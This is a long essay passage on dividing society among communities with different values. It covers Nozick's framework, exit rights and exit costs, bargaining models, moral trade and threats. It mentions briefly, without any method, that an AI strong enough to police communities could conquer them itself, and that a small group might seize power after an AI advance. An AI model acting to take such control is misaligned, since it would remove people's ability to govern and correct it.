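
The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger would split government up further. In *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe*, they propose "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions", which citizens set up themselves. Each provides one kind of service, covers whatever area suits that service, and competes for members with other providers of that service. *A New Concept of European Federalism* argues that Europe's treaties have suppressed competition between governments while encouraging it between firms.

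This would suit someone who shares only some of the church's objections. She could choose the church's hospitals and the general schools. With three value specifications for each of four services, she would have 3⁴ = 81 combinations to choose from, while secession would offer her two governments at most. Everyone could still be required to belong to some school jurisdiction, much as some countries require health insurance but let people choose the insurer. Otherwise childless people might join none and pay nothing.

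Wellman wants territory to be connected because he thinks a state can't keep the peace among neighbors who live under different authorities. AI weakens this argument a little, because software can easily look up which rules apply to each person and treat two patients in the same ward under different specifications. But neighbors still share roads and rivers, sign contracts with each other and marry each other. If a church member and an outsider divorce, they may want their daughter taught under different value specifications, and somebody with authority over both parents has to decide.

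## A world divided among communities with different values

If every dissenting group could govern itself, the result would be a *partition*, a lasting division of people, territory or resources among communities that each follow their own value specification. Disputes like the one between the divorced parents would then arise everywhere, so a partition needs a *framework authority* to keep the peace among the communities and ensure members can leave. This authority might consist of people, an AI or both.

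### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick worked out the best-known version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine the world they would most like to live in, with any inhabitants they like. That world comes into being, but everyone in it can then imagine another world and move there, and some will. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave in this way an *association*, and a world that stops some people from leaving an *east-berlin*. An association is *stable* if no member can imagine another one that she would rather live in and thinks would last.

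Nobody can live off the others in a stable association. Suppose ten people each grow 10 sacks of grain, and one makes himself king and takes half of what the other nine grow, leaving them 5 sacks each. The nine can imagine the same world without the king, where each would keep all 10, so they go there. The same reasoning applies to any group of members who would all do better on their own.

Competition also affects what each member gets. If a doctor's presence is worth 100 sacks of grain to a village, the village won't pay her more than 100, because it would then be better off without her. If it offers her 60, another village will offer 70, and the bidding will end near 100. Nozick concludes that each person receives her *marginal contribution*, the difference she makes to everyone else. Under this rule, somebody whose care requires more than she can contribute depends on gifts, or on finding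 a community whose members all accept another principle, such as equal shares. But people also value each other's company, so they could still contribute something if machines grew the grain.

In Nozick's model, you could imagine inhabitants who want nothing more than to be your slaves, and they would never leave. He therefore forbids designing people in ways you know will make them want your world. If the real world were divided among communities, it would need a similar ban, since a community could use AI tutors to raise children who can't picture living anywhere else.

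The other gap is that there may be no stable associations at all. If a community of *n* people produces *n*² and shares it equally, each member gets

*n*² / *n* = *n*

Somebody in a town of 1,000 then gets ten times as much as somebody in a village of 100. People would keep moving to larger communities, and with a fixed population they would all end up in the same one.

Real communities also differ from imagined ones in four ways that Nozick lists:

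- You can't create your neighbors, so too few people may want the community you want.
- Communities get in each other's way, so they need defenses and some means of settling disputes.
- It costs something to find out about other communities and to move.
- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

AI could make a suitable community easier to find and let small communities buy services that they couldn't staff themselves. It could also make it much easier to keep people ignorant.

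The part of the model that survives is a society in which people may found communities of any kind, join those that admit them, and leave. These communities don't have to be liberal. One might ban certain books, and another might pool all income and refuse an exemption to a member who wants to keep her salary. Nozick thinks a nation should let her opt out of sharing but a small community needn't, because its members have to face her nonconformity every day and may own their land together. So dividing the world among communities may strengthen a dissenter's right to leave but weaken her claim to an exemption.

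Nozick argues that dividing the world among different communities would be useful even if one kind of community were best for everybody. People are too complicated for anyone to design that community from scratch, so it is better to try many kinds and abandon those that fail. But this only works if people can easily leave. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that members may stay in a community because moving is too expensive, or because they wrongly believe that the community they would prefer is about to collapse.

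### An archipelago and its government

Nozick says little about how the framework authority would work. Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) fills in some of the details with a story.

Alexander begins with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. This rule is hard to apply to indirect harm, such as when a cigarette billboard leads more people to smoke. If the law ignores such effects, people can't have the surroundings they want. But if it counts them, everyone can claim that other people's habits damage society, and liberalism was supposed to end such disputes.

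He proposes letting people choose their surroundings. In his example, a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to settle one. Prude can then live in a town without racy novels, and Lewd can sail to one that has them. This will satisfy Prude if he cares only about his own town, but not if he minds what Lewd reads on another island.

The islands share a government called UniGov, which does several things:

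- It runs an army, which all the islands pay for, to stop any island from invading another.
- It prevents damage that spreads between islands. If one island's carbon emissions endanger the rest, it must cut them or face the army.
- It keeps out unwanted media. Nobody may broadcast to an island that doesn't want the broadcasts, or bring televisions to people who have given up technology.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who comes to one of its embassies and asks to leave. If her community tries to stop her, UniGov destroys its city.

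Free tickets aren't enough for children, who may not know they can leave or may believe that leaving is wicked. UniGov therefore has strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every island to tell children about the other communities and where to find an embassy. The teacher also tells them that the capital admits anyone, and that people who gather enough followers will be offered a ship to found a new community.

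The capital solves a problem that Nozick leaves unsolved. Communities in his framework choose whom to admit, so a person could be free to leave one but have nowhere to go.

The class is harder to defend. Alexander wants it to give children a basic view of the world without brainwashing them. But the parents in Maryland went to court over five storybooks, and some islands would be much stricter than those parents. An island may also refuse all other outside information, and its children would then hear about the rest of the world only from UniGov. Nozick describes a community that doesn't want its young people to know about a sexually free one a hundred miles away, but he doesn't say what should happen.

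The argument about indirect harm also arises between islands. Suppose one island holds dogfights, and the thought of them distresses people on the next. UniGov has to decide whether that distress counts as damage. If it does, Prude can again object to Lewd's library, but if it doesn't, nobody outside the island can protect the dogs.

Alexander's story also depends on empty islands. Ramsahoye (2026) notes in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that existing states own the vast majority of land, which leaves little for people who want to start a new kind of society.

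### Borders that keep ideas out and people in

People who expect superintelligence have taken up ideas similar to those of Nozick and Alexander, who weren't writing about AI. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state of society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this to climbing to high ground when you are lost in the wilderness. A viatopia might be rich, peaceful and good at cooperating, and it would keep many futures possible while people thought about their values. Ramsahoye quotes MacAskill as wanting it to be a society where many moral points of view can flourish. A partition could be one kind of viatopia, but it would then be temporary, whereas Nozick meant his framework to last.

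To work out what could keep a divided world divided, Ramsahoye considers two variables. One is how well each culture keeps its identity as members arrive, leave and have children. The other is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. High and low values of each give four outcomes:

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their identity | Enclosure: each community is sealed, and nobody can leave | Uplift: many cultures last, and people move among them |
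| Cultures lose their identity | Collapse: communities stagnate, and no outside influence can revive them | Takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

A fifth, mixed condition lies between these extremes, with cultures competing for survival and supremacy. Ramsahoye presents these outcomes as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The two variables affect each other, since a culture is harder to preserve when its borders are open. This makes uplift, the outcome Ramsahoye wants, difficult to maintain.

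Takeover could happen in several ways. Ideas might spread like a virus without anyone planning it, or a country that won the race to build advanced AI might impose its culture on the rest. Everyone might also willingly adopt one vision of a good society. Ramsahoye counts even this as a loss, because it would leave out things worth valuing that other cultures might have discovered. Nozick would not object, as long as everyone really did choose it. Anyone who still dissented might side with Ramsahoye, because they could be free to found their own community but find nobody to join it.

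The obvious defense against takeover is to close borders and filter what people see. In the part of Ramsahoye's article on the "Symmetry Problem," Aaron Aggarwal points out that these defenses also trap members, silence dissent and stop a community from learning that it is wrong. If foreign persuasion becomes powerful enough, each community may have to shut itself off to survive, even if no government orders it to.

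The church from the province that wanted to secede might use an AI filter to block machine-made propaganda against its faith, but the filter could also block letters from people who had left and were happy elsewhere. Aggarwal thinks that the solution, if there is one, is to make defenses selective, and that nobody yet knows whether this is possible. One selective design would let each adult turn off her own filter. But some people join a strict community to get away from temptation, and they may not want to be able to turn it off whenever they like. A wait of a few days before the filter turns off might suit them, as long as the community couldn't use that time to pressure them.

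### How many different values should hold power?

A partition could have three communities or three million. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers the related question of how many individuals should hold power after a rapid advance in AI, if the aim is to get close to the best possible future. Its answer is between ten thousand and a million, provided that they differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen humans do.

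The main model assumes that some moral view is correct and sorts powerholders into three types. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing beings, which the model treats as the right goal. *Rivals* want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. *Easygoers* care less and less about additional resources, so they buy up nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones to the other two types. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of what is left:

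*B* / (*B* + *R*)

Here *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* the number of rivals. If each powerholder has a chance *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival, the expected value with *N* powerholders is

*p* / (*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one person of either type. With a single powerholder, the chance is tiny, so the distant galaxies will probably go to waste. As *N* grows, the chance approaches 1 and adding more people stops helping.

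Eight billion powerholders would then do no harm, so the model needs another type to explain why there can be too many. A *destroyer* would ruin everything for everyone, perhaps by carrying out a reckless threat, and one is enough to reduce the value to zero. The table uses the model's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. The last column adds one destroyer per million, which is in the middle of the range the model's author guesses.

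| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 50% | almost 0 |

The other arguments for diversity also weaken as more people share power. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a good objection, but a few hundred powerholders with different views could challenge each other. A larger group can also fund what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes as things many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. If each person values a dollar spent on such a good at only a thousandth of a dollar spent on herself, a joint fund is worthwhile for everyone once it has at least 1,000 contributors.

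The diversity model has serious caveats, as its author acknowledges. The rates are guesses, and the estimate for bodhisattvas runs from one person in four to one in a million. A small group that seized power would probably consist of similar people, such as employees of one AI company, so it would be less diverse than the model assumes. The author also thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy everything, since the others could demand safeguards first. Because the model leaves out so much, the author's best guess is that the ideal number is above the model's range.

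Among other things, the model leaves out fairness. If a million people held power, more than 99.9% of humankind would have none, but in the model this is bad only if the future turns out worse. Similarly, a dissenter matters in the model because she might be right, and she has no independent claim to live by her values.

The destroyer is the most important part of the model for a partition. If a framework authority could reliably stop destroyers, the last column would look like the middle one, and there would be little reason to limit the number of communities. But the authority would have to be strong enough to watch every community.

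### The one thing nobody can leave

To stop any island from making a pandemic virus, the framework authority would have to inspect every laboratory. It would also use its own value specification to decide how old a child must be to leave on their own, or whether threatening someone with hell counts as coercion. People who can choose their community still can't choose the framework. Bader quotes an earlier critic, Fowler, who wrote that to the communities, "the minimal state is forcing its ideals on them." Stanger's federation of library-run AI systems avoids this problem only because it leaves the existing government in place above it.

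*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* distinguishes three kinds of utopian. *Existential* utopians want their kind of community to exist, *missionary* utopians hope to persuade everyone to join it, and *imperialistic* utopians are willing to force everyone into it. Nozick's framework suits existential utopians best and missionaries fairly well, but it is designed to stop imperialists. Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, admires the framework but speculates that most people interested in politics are imperialists. His evidence is anecdotal, but if he is even roughly right, the framework would have few supporters. Imperialists include fanatics who want heretics punished everywhere, but also more sympathetic people, such as someone who would use force to end dogfighting on every island.

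One reply is that the framework requires less of people than any alternative. Bader stresses that it doesn't ban imperialist communities. Fanatics may live together and run their community by their shared creed, as long as they don't force it on others. In principle, everyone's wishes about their own community can be satisfied together, but not everyone's wishes about other people's communities, because two fanatics with different creeds would each want to rule the other. Even abolishing the framework would satisfy only anarchists.

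Every possible order disappoints somebody at this level, so that can't be a special fault of partition. But the disappointed still have a complaint, because the framework applies Dworkin's rule about external preferences to whole communities and so excludes kind wishes about outsiders as well as cruel ones. A woman who can't stop thinking about dogfighting elsewhere gets little comfort from living in a village without it.

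A working framework would also need more rules than this reply suggests. Bader shows that if the only aim is for everybody to be in the community they like best, the authority could achieve it by killing the discontented or changing what they want. Forbidding this requires moral rules that Nozick's argument about utopia doesn't supply. The framework also needs a theory of property to decide when one community has seized another's assets. A dissenter might reject any of these rules, and UniGov adds laws on child-rearing and pollution.

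Another reply is that more people can accept the framework than could accept any single way of life. Nozick observes that most utopians think good people would freely choose their utopia, so they should not object to free choice, at least once people are good. Ramsahoye adds that even expansionist cultures might accept partition as a bargain, since it gives them secure territory and avoids war.

How long cultures would keep to the bargain depends on their chances of winning a war. Suppose a culture values territory in proportion to its size and expects a 5% chance of conquering the world. Even ignoring the losses from war, it should prefer a guaranteed tenth of the world. If a breakthrough in AI raises its chance to 30%, it should prefer to fight. Ramsahoye acknowledges that such a culture might only pretend to agree, and thinks the others would need defenses that reliably beat attacks. A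 bargain accepted for this reason gives a small community no protection if the balance of power changes.

Nozick also leaves the framework open to revision. He doesn't fix the form of the authority, and he suggests that different regions could try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the age for leaving home is too high. It doesn't help an imperialist, because Nozick wants the rule that nobody may force a way of life on anyone else to stay fixed.

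Revising the framework also requires a way to decide on changes, which would apply to every community. The framework authority would therefore have to combine the values of all the communities into one specification, as a collective value system does, though on fewer subjects. A majority that could change anything could abolish the right to leave, but any mistake in the basic rules would be permanent if nobody could change them. A framework would therefore need to keep options open to some degree and also make its structures somewhat hard to overturn, both of which are on MacAskill's provisional list for viatopia.

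Nozick says he has nothing special to add to what others have written about controlling a central authority. But an AI strong enough to stop any community from conquering the rest could probably conquer them itself, without needing human officials to obey it.

Great distance could provide a real exit from the framework. Ramsahoye expects that communities in distant parts of the universe would be out of each other's reach, because nothing travels faster than light and space is expanding. No outside authority could interfere with a dissenting group that settled there, even to rescue the group's children.

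### Bad communities that last

The children's situation is an extreme case of a more general worry that partition protects bad communities along with good ones. Nozick admits that the principle all the members of some world agree on "might be quite atrocious." Ramsahoye describes a future in which neither good societies nor harmful ones can expand, so the harmful ones last indefinitely. In the past, contact with outsiders sometimes ended cruel customs. Ramsahoye's example is the British East India Company's ban on burning widows in India, though the company was also a conqueror.

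Letting people leave may eventually empty a bad community that depends on recruits, but it may not empty one that raises its own members. If each couple has eight children and half of them leave as soon as they can, the community still doubles every generation, growing from 1,000 people to about a million in ten generations. Ramsahoye suggests that advanced AI might let states manufacture members who already share their values, in which case those states wouldn't need families to supply them.

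Leaving also helps only those who can ask to go. A ten-year-old might find the embassy, but a baby or a dog kept for fighting can't. Artificial minds that a community creates and mistreats may have no way to ask either.

Ramsahoye would therefore make the promise of non-interference conditional. Communities would have to meet minimum liberal standards, above all by letting people enter and leave, and the authority could use targeted, nonviolent measures against any that didn't. This would address regimes that stop people from leaving, but it would do less for victims who are allowed to leave but unable to, unless the minimum standards also protected them directly.

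Higher standards would let the authority end more cruelty, but they would also give it more chances to close a community that is only strange. Ramsahoye sees both dangers and wants a middle way, not worked out in detail, in which the system keeps correcting itself. The choice is hardest when outsiders can't tell whether a community is cruel or only strange. An authority that had judged the Amish only by their schooling, and not by how their children fared, might have closed their communities.

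## What leavers take with them, and what leaving costs

A framework authority can give everyone free travel out of a bad community, but someone who arrives elsewhere without savings, medical care or friends may wish she had stayed. Someone who foresees this may never leave.

In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke argued that anyone who lives in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant has no real choice about leaving his country, since he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compares him to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, because he would drown if he left.

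Hume adds that staying can count as consent only for people who think they have a choice, and most people believe they owe obedience to the government they were born under. The clearest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who moves to a country knowing its laws. An AI system's first users may resemble that foreigner, but their grandchildren will be more like the man on the ship.

Hume still thought people should usually obey, because society can't survive without government. But his argument about the passengers means that defenders of a collective value system can't claim people agreed to it just because they stayed.

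### Three kinds of exit cost

In *Culture and Equality*, Brian Barry sorted the costs of leaving a group into three kinds. *Intrinsic* costs come with leaving any group, as when someone who quits a choir can no longer sing in its concerts. *Associative* costs come from things the remaining members have a right to do, such as no longer inviting the person who left to dinner. *External* costs come from things they have no right to do, such as beating that person up or getting them fired from an unrelated job. Barry thought the state should prevent or compensate for only the external costs.

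In a chapter reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003), Barry says that a group may expel members who break its rules, but may not inflict "gratuitous losses" on people who leave. He also mentions that Germans who rejected their prince's religion could emigrate after the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, but this right was worth little in practice because they first had to pay off their debts to the prince, which could be impossible.

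Barry's categories can be applied to a country where one AI system provides medicine and protection and pays everyone an income from what its machines produce. A woman who leaves the system might face these costs:

| | Intrinsic | Associative | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | She loses the advice of a system that has known her for years | Members' clinics charge her what foreigners pay | The system withholds her medical records or turns her away in an emergency |
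| Protection | The system stops guarding her house | Members keep her out of their private clubs | Members rob her and go unpunished |
| Income | She gets no share of what the machines earn after she goes | Members prefer to buy from one another | The system takes her savings or a pension she has already earned |

The woman can bear associative costs only while somebody else will deal with her. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical town where all the white families agree not to hire the one black family, sell to them or sit in the same room with them, and to shun any white person who won't join in. Everyone follows purely liberal rules, yet the black family can't live there. An AI system that supplies a whole country is like that town. If one pharmacist refuses to serve the woman, she can try another, but if the system refuses, she goes without. Its refusal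 to supply necessities should therefore count as an external cost.

Her lost income is also hard to classify. If she can live on wages, losing the payment is an ordinary result of leaving. If machines do nearly all the work, she has no wages to live on and is no freer to leave than the man on Hume's ship. But if leavers kept the full payment without having to follow any rules, nearly everyone would have a reason to leave in name only. A fair rule might let her keep what she has earned, buy medicine at cost, and take some capital with her.

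She may also need help getting into another society. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* argues that a narrow right of exit should come with this help, and that such policies should be aimed at adults, not children. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) examines the Amish custom of *rumspringa*, in which 16-year-olds get a year or more to try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to join the church. It argues that people who would tolerate groups like the Amish greatly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while people who would reform them overlook how much interference providing one would take. For example, a teenager who left school at 14 may spend a year trying these things without learning how to earn a living outside the community.

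### How a right to leave helps people who stay

A right to leave can be valuable even if nobody uses it. Take a majority and a group of dissenters who can produce 100 units of wealth if they share an AI system, and who have to agree on how to divide it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that depends on the disagreement point, which here is what each side would have if they separated. Call these amounts *d* for the dissenters and *m* for the majority. The Nash solution picks the shares *x* and *y* that make this product as large as possible:

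(*x* − *d*)(*y* − *m*)

If both sides care only about how much they get, and value every unit equally, each receives its disagreement point plus half the surplus, which is whatever they gain by staying together. The dissenters' share is

*x* = *d* + (100 − *d* − *m*) / 2

If the dissenters would leave with nothing, *d* might be 0 and *m* might be 60. The surplus is then 40, and the dissenters get 20. A right to take some of the shared equipment with them could raise *d* to 30 and lower *m* to 50. The surplus falls to 20, but the dissenters now get 40. Nobody leaves in either case, because both sides do better together, but the right to take equipment doubles what the dissenters get.

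The majority therefore has a reason to make leaving expensive. If it imposes a departure tax of 10, *d* falls to 20 and *m* rises to 60, so the dissenters' share drops from 40 to 30 even though nobody ever pays the tax.

Negotiators could also divide the surplus in proportion to what each side would have alone. With disagreement points of 30 and 50, the dissenters would get 37.5, slightly less than under Nash's rule. With 0 and 60, they would get nothing.

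None of this shows that the resulting shares are fair. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *mind the Economy/ Justice 127* explains, Barry thought that an agreement between unequal parties often just reflects their bargaining power, and that a just arrangement needs principles nobody could reasonably reject from a position of equality. Nash's formula is still useful if Barry is right, because designers of a collective value system can choose its exit terms and use the formula to see how those terms would affect everyone who stays.

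### When part of a group can do better alone

With more than two communities, some may leave together. Economists call a division of wealth stable against such exits if it lies in the *core*, meaning no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving.

In this example, communities A, B and C produce 120 together. Each would produce 20 alone. A and B own most of the power plants, so the two of them would produce 90 together, while either one paired with C would produce only 60.

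A and B would leave under equal shares of 40, even if those look fair, because they would get only 80 between them and could make 90 as a pair. Shares of 45 for A, 45 for B and 30 for C would keep all three in. A and B would get their 90, the other pairs would get 75 instead of the 60 they could make, and everyone would get more than the 20 they could make alone. C can't bargain for more than 30 of the 120, however badly its people need it, because A and B would leave if they got less than 90.

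If every pair could produce 90, no division of the 120 that the three communities produce together would hold. Each pair would demand at least 90, for a total of 270. That total counts each community twice, so meeting all three demands would take 135. If A and B left with 45 each, C could offer B 50 to switch partners and keep 40. A could then offer C 45 to leave B, and the offers could continue forever, even though the three produce most when they stay together.

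A modest exit cost can stop this. If leaving cost a pair 10, it would have 80 left, and equal shares of 40 would be enough to keep everyone in. So some exit costs are worth having, though a majority that wants to trap a minority can make the same argument. In this case, any cost above 10 would be hard to justify.

### Dividing what everybody built

The disagreement point depends on what leavers may take. Suppose the church's province, with 2.5 million of the country's 40 million people, secedes. The country's data centers, robots and power plants are worth $800 billion. Only 2% of them are in the province, but its people paid 4% of the taxes that paid for them.

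| Rule | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers keep what they hold now | 2% | $16 billion |
| Everyone gets an equal share | 6.25% | $50 billion |
| Leavers take what they contributed | 4% | $32 billion |

The simplest rule is that each side keeps what it already holds, since assets such as power plants can stay where they are. But the outcome then depends on where the government built, and a government that expected trouble from the church could build everything elsewhere. The rule also preserves any injustice in how people got what they have.

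The rule also favors rich leavers, because people with money and somewhere to go have a high *d* in Nash's formula. Lynch's *Chasing Utopia, Startup Style* describes Próspera, a settlement on a Honduran island that investors founded under a special law giving such zones their own courts and business rules. Honduras elected a government that had promised to repeal the law, and in 2022 its congress partially approved the repeal. Próspera responded by claiming nearly $11 billion, about a third of the country's annual output. Lynch also quotes the historian Quinn Slobodian, who thinks the threat of capital moving to such zones is used to blackmail welfare states.

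Equal shares protect people who own nothing, and Angell and Huseby make them a condition of secession. Deciding whom to count is difficult because a community could increase its share by having more children or, if artificial minds count as people, by copying those minds. The parties could prevent this by basing shares on the population at a date before anyone announces a plan to leave.

Rewarding contributions seems fair to people who worked hard, but contributions are difficult to measure when people depend on one another. In the first three-community example, A adds 60 if it joins last, B also adds 60, and C adds 30. Paying each community that amount would take 150, but only 120 is available. The economist Lloyd Shapley suggested paying each member the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining. His method gives 45, 45 and 30, which here is also in the core. But it gives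 little to people too ill to work and nothing to newborn children.

Courts have sometimes allowed communities to give leavers nothing. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Manitoba colony of Hutterites, Christian farmers who own their property in common, had expelled a group of men after they joined another church. The men asked for a share of the colony's assets. Canada's Supreme Court refused because they had agreed that everything belonged to the colony. They had worked there for years, so they would have received something if the assets had been divided either equally or by contribution. The colony could reply that paying them would force it to sell land that the remaining members needed.

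Countries that split usually mix rules for dividing property. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, public buildings and land went to whichever republic they stood in, and the two governments divided most other federal property two to one, roughly in line with their populations.

AI makes one part of the division easier, because software can be copied. The church could take a complete copy of the country's medical AI. The two sides would have to divide only the computers, electricity and staff that keep it running.

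### Places that nobody owns

Dissenters who settle empty land take nothing from those they leave, but Hume expected their old prince to still claim them as subjects. Lynch recounts a similar case in which an American software engineer and his partner lived for a time in a fiberglass box about 12 nautical miles from Phuket, Thailand. They believed they were outside Thai waters. The government thought they might be starting a new state and accused them of a crime punishable by life imprisonment or death. They fled, and the navy towed the box ashore.

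Space offers far more room. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but it says little about how to share resources. Distant galaxies can't be divided according to current holdings or past contributions, because nobody holds or made them. If the first to arrive may keep whatever they find, nearly everything will go to the community with the best AI and the fastest ships, leaving little for a slower community of dissenters.

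The case for equal shares is strongest in space, since dividing it this way doesn't take anything from anybody. By some estimates, spacecraft could eventually reach several billion galaxies, roughly one for each person alive. Dissenters could use their shares to found a community there or sell them to pay for one on Earth. People born later would also need shares, so handing out everything at once would be unwise.

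### Trading over moral differences

People can have equal shares without getting the same kind of thing. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people with different moral views can each make the world better by their own standards. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both are pleased with the result even though neither has changed the other's mind.

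The same idea could apply to dividing the universe. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread as much joy as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth while the utilitarians settle distant galaxies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the environmentalists value the Earth at 90 and the rest of the universe at 10, while the utilitarians value them at 1 and 99. If each group gets half of the Earth and half of the rest, each ends up with 50. If they trade so that the environmentalists get the Earth and the utilitarians get the rest, the environmentalists end up with 90 and the utilitarians with 99.

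Two sides gain less from trade when they want the same thing for different purposes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Each would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than with the other. Very rich groups could end up in Annie and Bob's position, because once they have satisfied their more limited wishes, they may all want as many galaxies as they can get.

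Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. Advanced AI might be able to check this or write contracts that nobody could break. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Dissenters who ask for concessions in return for staying face the same doubt, because the majority can't be sure they would otherwise have left.

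People have made few moral trades so far. In 2000 and 2004, websites matched American voters who wanted to swap votes between states. In 2012, another site planned to let Democrats and Republicans cancel out their donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could use it. Pelc (2025) finds that moral trade could make people in polarized societies better off, depending on how the exchange is designed. People's religiosity and style of moral reasoning also affected their responses.

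### Threats

Threats can ruin these deals for dissenters. In the bargain over 100 units, the dissenters got 40 because they could leave with 30. If the majority can credibly threaten to wreck their new settlement, the dissenters' disagreement point might fall from 30 to −10, while the majority's stays at 50. The surplus is then 60, and the dissenters get −10 + 30 = 20, the same as when they had no right to take anything with them.

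Dissenters can make threats too. If they could sabotage the majority's power plants on their way out and lower its disagreement point from 50 to 10, they would get 60 instead of 40. Such threats reward whoever can do the most damage, much as the random dictator in the moral parliament rewards people who want a hell for everyone else.

Forethought warns that even a few carried-out threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. People with good values may also lose most of what they own to extortion, because they are less willing to make threats. Forethought is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that such a system would last.

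One remedy is to define the disagreement point as what each side would have if the other left it alone. The majority could then stop sharing its future income with the dissenters, but it would gain nothing by threatening to attack them. This rule requires someone to tell a threat from an honest plan. *Counterfactual Trust* considers a neighbor who says he will expand his house and block your ocean view unless you pay him. If he really wants the extra rooms, but less than you want the view, paying him leaves you both better off. If he made up the plan to get your money, he is extorting you. An outsider can hardly tell the two cases apart, and that may be why people prohibit such deals.

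### Two exits that people have used

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of payments and contracts that many computers maintain together. In June 2016, somebody exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $50 million. Most users agreed to switch to new software that returned the money to the investors. A minority objected that nobody should alter a record that was supposed to be permanent, and they kept running the old software. Their version became Ethereum Classic.

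The split on 20 July 2016 left almost nothing to divide, because a person who had owned 10 ether now had 10 on each blockchain. But most developers and users moved to the majority's blockchain, which also kept the name, and coins on the old one, Ethereum Classic, were worth far less. The dissenters also lost protection, because a blockchain of this kind is safer when more computers help to run it. Attackers rewrote parts of Ethereum Classic's record in 2019 and again in 2020. By Barry's standards, the majority had done the dissenters no wrong, since it only chose to go elsewhere.

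MolochDAO, an online fund that started in 2019 to pay for work on Ethereum, lets members leave one at a time. Its rule is called *ragequit*:

1. Members vote on whether to spend some of the fund.
2. If the proposal passes, nothing happens for about a week.
3. During that week, anyone who didn't vote for it can give up her shares and withdraw the same fraction of the money.
4. The fund then pays for the proposal with what is left.

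Suppose the fund holds $1 million and members with 60% of the shares vote to take all of it. The others can leave with $400,000, so the majority gets only its own $600,000. Because the rule makes it pointless to rob the minority, the members don't need a court or a definition of theft.

The rule can also attract people who only want to cash out. In 2023, holders of more than half the tokens in Nouns, a fund with a similar rule, left with about $27 million. Many had bought tokens for less than each token's share of the fund, so they made a quick profit by leaving.

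These funds can pay leavers easily because they hold money. A national AI system would mostly hold data centers, hospitals and power plants, and to pay a tenth of the population leaving at once, it might have to sell equipment that everyone else relied on. It could pay them in installments, but people with no other income would need the first one on the day they left.

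## Rules from which nobody may opt out

Even a generous right to leave, with a payment on departure, needs a *floor*, a set of rules that bind every community whatever its members prefer. The two main reasons are that some people, such as babies, can't leave, and that some communities endanger people who never joined them, for example by releasing a dangerous virus.

### A right to leave as the only right

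The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would make very few rules binding on everyone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a sea of mutual toleration in which each community is an island with its own rules. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) quotes his claim that the right to leave is the individual's "only fundamental right". In his view, a community may grant its members other rights, but outsiders can't insist on them.

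Kukathas bases this on conscience, which he considers the most important human motive. Some people's consciences don't value freedom or equality, so a state that imposed liberal rights on their community would make them live in a way they believe is wrong. He also doesn't think a good life has to be an examined one. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) retells Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his own area. The fisherman has family, friends, skills he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning, and he may be better off if nobody challenges his beliefs.

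Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, discuss another of Kukathas's examples. Fatima, a wife and mother in a village, accepts that role and doesn't want to live anywhere else. Kukathas counts her as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave, because nobody would stop her. He also denies that leaving has to be easy. An employer who raises your wages gives you more to lose by quitting, but does you no wrong.

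He admits that groups in his society could mutilate girls' genitals and that children would be "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he distrusts the alternative, a state with the authority to decide what is right for everyone. Norton agrees that states have often intervened badly, but sees this as a reason for caution, not proof that they should never intervene. The case for distrust is stronger if the authority is a superintelligence, because people might be unable to reverse its mistakes.

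### Exits that girls can't use

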